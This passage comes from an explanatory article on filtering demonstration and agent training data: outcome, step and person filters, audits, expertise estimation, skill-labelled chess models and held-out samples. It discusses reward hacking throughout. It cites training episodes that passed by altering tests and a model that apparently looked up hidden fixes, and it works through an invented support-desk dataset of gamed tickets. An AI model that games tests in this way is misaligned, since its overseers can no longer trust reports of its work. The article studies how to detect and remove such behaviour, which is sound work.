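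The researchers also tested changes to the episode filter. Dropping about 500 low-quality successes, including some that had passed by altering the tests, raised the smaller model's score from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 failed episodes that had found the right file but not the right fix raised it further, to 42.2%. Gains this small could partly be chance, but the second is consistent with the earlier evidence that failed episodes can contain good work.

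In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied the same masking to agents that analyse satellite data. They kept successful episodes that contained errors, arguing that a small model trained only on error-free ones won't learn how to respond when a tool fails. The episodes came from an openly available AI model that had received hints based on its earlier failures.

This stage used only 12 training tasks and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 176 test tasks from 31.8% to 41.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 19.3% to 46.6%. These figures compare models with and without this stage, so they reflect the choice of episodes and the hints as well as the masking.

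AI-written episodes may suit step filters unusually well, because a failed command often produces an error message that a program can find. When one model writes every episode, there are also no differences between authors for a person filter to use.

### Where does the quality vary?

Much of the pattern makes sense if we ask whether quality differs mainly between people, between one person's episodes, or within episodes. A developer can measure this by scoring a sample of steps and treating each score as a sum:

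step quality = overall average + person + episode + step.

The last three terms are deviations from the average. If they are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. Suppose each person has m episodes of T steps. The developer calculates three variances from the scores:

- W is the variance of step scores within an episode, averaged over all episodes.
- B is the variance of one person's episode averages, averaged over all people.
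- A is the variance of the people's overall averages.

Episode averages differ partly because each contains a limited number of steps, and people's averages differ partly because each covers a limited number of episodes. Subtracting these effects gives

step variance = W

episode variance = B − W/T

person variance = A − B/m.

Suppose each support agent has 20 tickets with 10 replies each, and a reviewer's scores give W = 4, B = 1 and A = 0.35. The step variance is 4, the episode variance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and the person variance is 0.35 − 1/20 = 0.3. About 82% of the total variance is within tickets, 12% is between one agent's tickets and 6% is between agents, so excluding agents could do little for quality at this desk.

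W also contains the reviewer's own errors. The developer can estimate these by having a second reviewer score the same replies independently. If both reviewers are equally reliable, the error variance is half the variance of the differences between their scores, and the developer subtracts it from W. The calculation also assumes that agents handle similar tickets and that one bad reply doesn't make another more likely. If it does, some of the variation within tickets will look like variation between them.

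With perfect scores, the finest filter would improve average quality the most, because it can remove a bad reply wherever it occurs. Scoring errors change this. If true quality and errors both follow bell curves, keeping the better half of the units raises average quality by

0.80 × V/√(V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality among those units and N is the variance of the scoring error. Averaging over a ticket or an agent's record reduces N.

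Two example desks have the same numbers of tickets and replies as before. Each has a total quality variance of 10 and an error variance of 30 for a single reply. At the first desk, the quality variance is 6 between agents, 2 between tickets and 2 within tickets. At the second, it is 0.5 between agents, 1.5 between tickets and 8 within tickets.

| Filter | Gain when agents differ most | Gain when replies within tickets differ most |
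|---|---|---|
| By agent | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| By ticket | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| By reply | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Without scoring errors, filtering by reply would gain 2.52 at both desks. The errors halve that gain, and at the first desk they make filtering by reply the worst choice.

RoboMimic resembles the first desk, with operators of clearly different skill, and Sirius-Fleet resembles the second. This calculation may also explain why SCIZOR gained from mixing in the episode average, which is less noisy than the score of one step. It doesn't explain everything, because it measures only the quality of the data and not the amount. On the Square task, removing weaker operators raised data quality but lowered success.

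### What success rates leave out

These comparisons measured task success, but not how closely each filtered policy resembled the demonstrators or whether one filter led to more exploits than another. Sojib and colleagues explicitly limited their work to honest mistakes, leaving out people who try to mislead the system.

Filters that rely on the trained system's own results have a serious gap. CUPID counts an attempt as +1 whenever it passes the success check, so if an exploit can pass that check, the recordings that taught it will get high scores. The robot tasks gave little opportunity for this, since a can is either in the bin or not.

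Tao and colleagues found signs of this problem in software. Some versions of their benchmark accidentally let a model look up the correct fix in the project's history. The researchers had hidden such fixes from the model that wrote the training episodes, but their larger trained model still solved more problems when the fixes were available (57.6%) than when they were not (52.6%), which suggests that it looked some of them up. They tested the filters only on the version without the fixes, so the results don't show whether masking errors or dropping suspect episodes changed how often the model cheated.

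## What do the three filters do to one dataset, and can they be combined?

Nobody knows exactly which tickets in a real archive are exploits, so this comparison uses an invented dataset. Suppose 100 support agents each record 100 tickets. Ordinary agents close 1% of their tickets without solving them, experts never do, and a third group, the gamers, do so with half of theirs. Of their remaining tickets, ordinary agents and gamers solve 60% and experts solve 80%. Every exploit passes the proxy, because the database counts it as a closed ticket.

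| Group | Agents | Exploits | Real solutions | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 80 | 4,752 | 3,168 | 60.4% |
| Experts | 10 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Gamers | 10 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 580 | 5,852 | 3,568 | 64.3% |

An outcome filter discards the 3,568 failures but none of the 580 exploits, so exploits rise from 5.8% of the raw data to 9.0% of the remaining 6,432 tickets.

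Keeping the 20 agents with the best pass rates does more damage. Experts and gamers both pass 80% of their tickets, so the filter keeps both groups, and 500 of the 20 agents' 2,000 tickets (25%) are exploits. More reliable track records wouldn't help, because a gamer's true pass rate is 80%. The 20 agents solve only 55% of their tickets, compared with 58.5% for all 100 agents.

For the step filter, suppose each ticket has one step where an exploit is possible, and a reviewer checks that step on all 10,000 tickets. The reviewer catches 80% of exploits and wrongly rejects 2% of honest steps. That leaves 116 exploits and about 9,232 honest steps, so the exploit rate at that step falls to 1.2%. A second check by the same reviewer may not remove many more, because the remaining 116 are the exploits this reviewer misses.

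### Checking a few tickets from everyone

The filter on people did badly because it relied on pass rates, but it does much better with evidence of how agents behaved. Suppose an auditor who makes no mistakes reads five random tickets from each agent, 500 in all, and finds 29 exploits, the expected number. If the developer deletes only those 29 tickets, the exploit rate falls from 5.8% to 5.5%. If the developer excludes every agent caught at least once, the rate falls to about 1.0%.

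A gamer escapes the audit only if all five audited tickets are honest, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An ordinary agent has a 4.9% chance of getting caught, so the rule removes about four of the 80 ordinary agents. It also discards the gamers' honest tickets. In total, the developer loses about 870 honest tickets to remove about 490 exploits.

One finding achieves more when the developer applies it to its author because exploits cluster in a few people. Let m be the average exploit rate across agents and v the variance of their individual rates. An agent who exploits twice as often is twice as likely to be the author of a randomly chosen exploit. Averaging the agents' rates with those weights gives the expected exploit rate on the author's other tickets:

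m + v/m.

Here m is 0.058 and v is 0.0217, so the expected rate is about 43%. Deleting the ticket removes one exploit, and excluding its author removes about 43 more.

The auditor doesn't have to be perfect. If the step reviewer from the earlier example reads five tickets per agent, and the developer excludes everyone with a rejected step, the exploit rate falls to 1.3%. This takes 500 reviews, and reviewing all 10,000 tickets gives a rate only slightly lower, at 1.2%. But the rule excludes ten or eleven ordinary agents and one expert, mostly because of false alarms.

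Longer audits bring smaller and smaller gains, even with a perfect auditor.

| Tickets audited per agent | Exploits in the remaining data | Ordinary agents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 14.6 |

Auditing about five tickets per agent removes nearly all the gamers, and further auditing mostly removes ordinary agents for a single lapse. To protect ordinary agents better, the developer could read ten more tickets from each agent caught once and exclude only those caught again. This takes about 136 extra readings and spares nine in ten of the ordinary agents caught in the first round, while the exploit rate stays at about 1.0%.

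Survey organisations already audit people this way. IPA, a research non-profit, requires "backchecks" on all its survey projects, which compare how surveyors ask questions with how experts on the team ask them. The results can lead to more training, a revised questionnaire or changes to the team.

Audits of online workers often affect only future work. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 workers label sentences from 200 scientific abstracts, in batches of 50. The researchers labelled ten abstracts in each batch themselves, reviewed the workers with the worst statistics, and stopped those who kept giving wrong labels from working on later batches. A developer still has to decide what to do with a barred worker's earlier work. All of it is suspect if the worker was always careless, but if the carelessness is recent, it makes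 more sense to drop only the bad batch.

### When catching someone reveals little

Excluding people loses its advantage if exploits are spread evenly among them. Suppose each of the 100 agents exploits on 5.8% of their tickets. The variance v is then zero, so an agent who is caught is no more likely than any other to have exploited on their other tickets. The one-strike rule excludes about 26 agents and leaves an exploit rate of 5.5%, the same as deleting the 29 tickets. The developer can check for this before excluding anyone by measuring how much of the variance is between people.

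Exploits that auditors can't see are a worse problem. Suppose the gamers use a method that looks like honest work, while the occasional exploits of ordinary agents are easy to spot. Auditors then catch about four ordinary agents and no gamers, and excluding those four raises the exploit rate slightly, to 6.0%. Even if auditors recognised the gamers' method one time in ten, the rate would fall only to 4.9%.

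*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that automatic quality scores based only on a robot's actions miss the structural defects that make trained policies worse.

Another common shortcut is to judge workers by how often they agree with one another. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired online workers to label the stance of Reddit posts. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, but some still gave random or contrary labels. Fraudulent workers can keep high approval rates because many clients are afraid that rejecting work will get them a bad review. The researchers then measured how often each worker agreed with the majority of the others, and let only those with at least 20 labels and 50% agreement continue.

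This catches people who click at random. But most of the posts took neither side, so someone who always chose "neither" without reading would agree with the majority most of the time.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that real spammers often behave like that. They tested three ways of ranking annotators by their labels on two datasets that included known spammers. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give fixed answers rather than random ones. The methods often removed honest people with minority opinions instead. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Removing more moved the average label further from that of the known honest annotators, whichever method was used. In one dataset 19% of the annotators were spammers, but no method classified people more accurately than removing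 nobody.

### Using filters in sequence

The filters can be applied in sequence. The table shows the exploit rate in the invented dataset after different sequences, using the perfect audit of five tickets per agent and the step reviewer who catches 80% of exploits. For step review, the rate is the share of accepted steps that are exploits.

| Filters | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Best 20 agents by pass rate, then tickets that passed | 31% |
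| Audit of agents | 1.0% |
| Audit of agents, then tickets that passed | 1.6% |
| Audit of agents, then step review | 0.2% |
| Audit of agents, then tickets that passed, then step review | 0.3% |

Combining two filters that use the same flawed score makes the problem worse, but combining an audit with a step review works better than using either alone. The 0.2% figure holds only if the two reviewers don't miss the same exploits. If the gamers escaped the audit because their method is hard to recognise, the step review will probably miss it too.

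The outcome filter raises the exploit rate wherever it comes in the sequence, but it does little harm after the audit, and a developer may accept that harm to remove the failures. Outcomes can also speed up the audit, because exploits always pass and the auditor can read only tickets that passed. Reading five such tickets per agent reduces a gamer's chance of escaping detection from 3% to 0.7%.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019, combined filtering by person with filtering by episode. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, then continued training on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In one type of match, this second step raised its win rate against a built-in opponent from 87% to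 96%.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) repeated the pattern, training on 309,571 games and then on 1,500 in which at least one player was rated above 6,200. The second stage raised the win rate from 85% to 90%. An earlier change to the mix of steps, which adjusted how often certain recorded actions appeared in training, had brought a larger gain, from 68% to 85%.

After training to copy winners rated above 6,200, AlphaStar had an average rating of only 3,699, above 84% of human players. It needed reinforcement learning to reach the top 0.2%, and during that training the researchers penalised it for moving away from the policy it had learned from people.

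AlphaStar trained on strong players and then on wins, the same kind of sequence that produced 31% exploits in the invented dataset. This was safe in StarCraft because winning was the actual goal. A support desk could also train broadly first and on selected examples last, but use different evidence to select them. It could exclude agents whom an audit had confirmed were gaming the check, train on everyone else, and finish with tickets that both passed the check and had a reviewer's approval. The audit should come before the broad stage, because a policy that has already imitated agents who gamed the check may keep some of what it learned.

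Developers also combine filters when AI models write the episodes. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined an outcome filter with a preference for certain steps. They sampled eight attempts at each mathematics problem and kept at most one that reached the right answer, preferring attempts that had recovered from a failed tool call. They also balanced the collection so that no single tool dominated.

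### Estimating where each person is skilled

Excluding a gamer also discards about 50 honest tickets, which gamers handle as well as ordinary agents do. ILEED, Beliaev and colleagues' method for estimating expertise while learning a policy, can keep those tickets and weight each person's demonstrations differently depending on the situation.

At the exploitable step, an agent can either exploit or not. If the ideal policy never exploits, ILEED's formula gives an agent with expertise ρ a (1 − ρ)/2 chance of exploiting. Expertise values of 1 for experts, 0.98 for ordinary agents and 0 for gamers then match the behaviour of all three groups exactly. With enough data, ILEED could learn never to exploit at this step, without any audit.

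It can do so only because the groups differ. If everyone exploits on 5.8% of tickets, the data fit two explanations equally well. Either the ideal policy exploits 5.8% of the time and everyone follows it perfectly, or the ideal policy never exploits and everyone has an expertise of 0.884. Beliaev and colleagues point out this ambiguity and prove that the method can recover the ideal policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and the situations overlap in suitable ways.

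ILEED lets each demonstrator's estimated expertise vary by situation, which helped when demonstrators were skilled at different tasks. In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators each mastered a different task and acted almost at random on the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 out of 1 across the tasks, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators had mastered every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94. In the other experiments, including those with human recordings, letting expertise vary by situation did not improve the results.

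The benefit also depends on which operators' recordings are used. Trained on recordings from only the two worst operators on RoboMimic's Square task, ILEED succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for behavioural cloning with memory. Trained on recordings from all six, both succeeded 78% of the time.

ILEED treats mistakes as random, but people who game a measure have a consistent aim. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) therefore gives each person two parameters, one for how precisely they pursue their aim and one for how far that aim differs from the true one. The method, IRLEED, infers the true aim from what the demonstrators have in common.

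In a simulated moon landing with biased demonstrators, ILEED reached about 85% of the best demonstrator's score, while the version of IRLEED that learned from the same fixed recordings reached 114% to 134%. IRLEED is still not guaranteed to find the true goal because, as with ILEED, a bias that most demonstrators share could look like the goal.

### Labelling skill instead of removing people

Developers can also keep all the data and label each episode with the demonstrator's skill. The policy then learns how people at each skill level behave, and the developer chooses a level when running the policy. *AlphaStar Unplugged* gives its policies each recorded player's rating during training and normally sets the rating to the highest value during play.

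Chess has the longest series of such models. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which predicts the move a person would make instead of the best move. Maia has a separate model for each rating band, trained only on players in that band. Each model was most accurate for players rated near its own band, and its accuracy declined smoothly for players further away.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the older, separate models with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three skill groups, the single model predicted 53.3% of moves, while the best of the older models predicted 51.4%. It was also more consistent between levels. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the older models.

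*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which reached 57.1% on a different test set. Maia-3 represents each rating as a mixture of a very weak and a very strong player (1,500 is 70% weak and 30% strong), so it can use what it learns from players at one level to predict players at another. Most recorded games come from the middle of the rating range, so the researchers resampled the games to give all levels equal weight. *Matilda* (2026) describes a similar network for Go that takes a player's strength and the era as labels.

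The narrowest label is a single person's name. According to *Matilda*, adapting Maia to one player improved its predictions by 4–5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games from that player. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games.

Labelling demonstrations instead of filtering them keeps all the data, but it doesn't help if the labels can't separate experts from gamers. Suppose a developer labels the invented tickets with each agent's pass rate and requests 80%. The policy imitates both experts and gamers and exploits on 25% of tickets, as it would after filtering. If the labels also include the audit result, the developer can request a high pass rate and a clean audit. The policy then imitates the experts and the few gamers the audit missed, and exploits on about 1.4% of tickets. A filter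 with the same two criteria would leave only about 1,030 tickets, whereas the labelled policy can learn general skills from all 10,000.

It can also learn the exploits. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They tested its internal state for information about 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, and found it about equally well represented at every rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the model's accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

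The label had changed how the model used what it had learned, but had not removed it. Similarly, a support system that behaves like an honest expert on request may still retain the gamers' methods, and further training could bring the gaming back. Developers who want the system never to learn an exploit have to remove it from the data or mask it.

### Holding back an unfiltered sample

A filter's side effects can go unnoticed if the test set has passed the same filter, because it lacks the cases that were removed. Maia-3's training data include only blitz, a fast form of chess, and leave out the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared Maia-3 with a newer model that also takes the remaining time as an input. The newer model was already ahead on the kinds of positions Maia-3 was built for.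 Its lead grew when the test set also included blitz moves made under time pressure, then more than doubled on the full test set, which added the faster bullet games. The models differ in other ways too, so the filter may explain only part of the gap.

Many developers can't run such a check because they no longer have the original data. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam filters and found only two that still contained both the individual answers and the known spammers. Some of the researchers they contacted had lost the spammers' responses.

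The remedy is to set aside a random sample before any filtering and never train on it. The sample should contain a few tickets from many people. In the invented dataset, 500 random tickets estimate the overall exploit rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Taking all the tickets of five random agents also gives 500, but the standard error is about 6.6 points because the estimate depends heavily on how many of the five are gamers.

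To see how much a filter has changed behaviour, the developer can train one policy on all the remaining data and another on the filtered data, then calculate the average of

log π_all(a|s) − log π_filtered(a|s)

over the steps in the held-back sample. A large average means that the filtered policy gives much less probability to what people actually did. Averaging separately for each type of ticket, language or region shows where the change is concentrated. If the filter has removed an action completely, the second term can become infinite, so the developer should list such actions separately.

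This measures the size of a change, not whether the change is good. At the exploitable step in the invented dataset, the average is about 0.007 after the outcome filter, 0.055 after the audit and 0.130 after selecting agents by pass rate. The audit moves the policy further from the raw data than the outcome filter does because it removes most of the exploits. To find out whether a filter helped, someone has to read the held-back tickets, count the exploits and honest solutions, and do the same for the trained system's work on similar requests.

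The tickets used in the audit can't also be used to test whether it worked. Every agent who remains under the one-strike rule had five clean tickets, so the exploit rate in those tickets is zero, while the true rate is about 1.0%. Measuring the remaining exploits requires a fresh sample, preferably checked by a different auditor who might notice what the first one missed.
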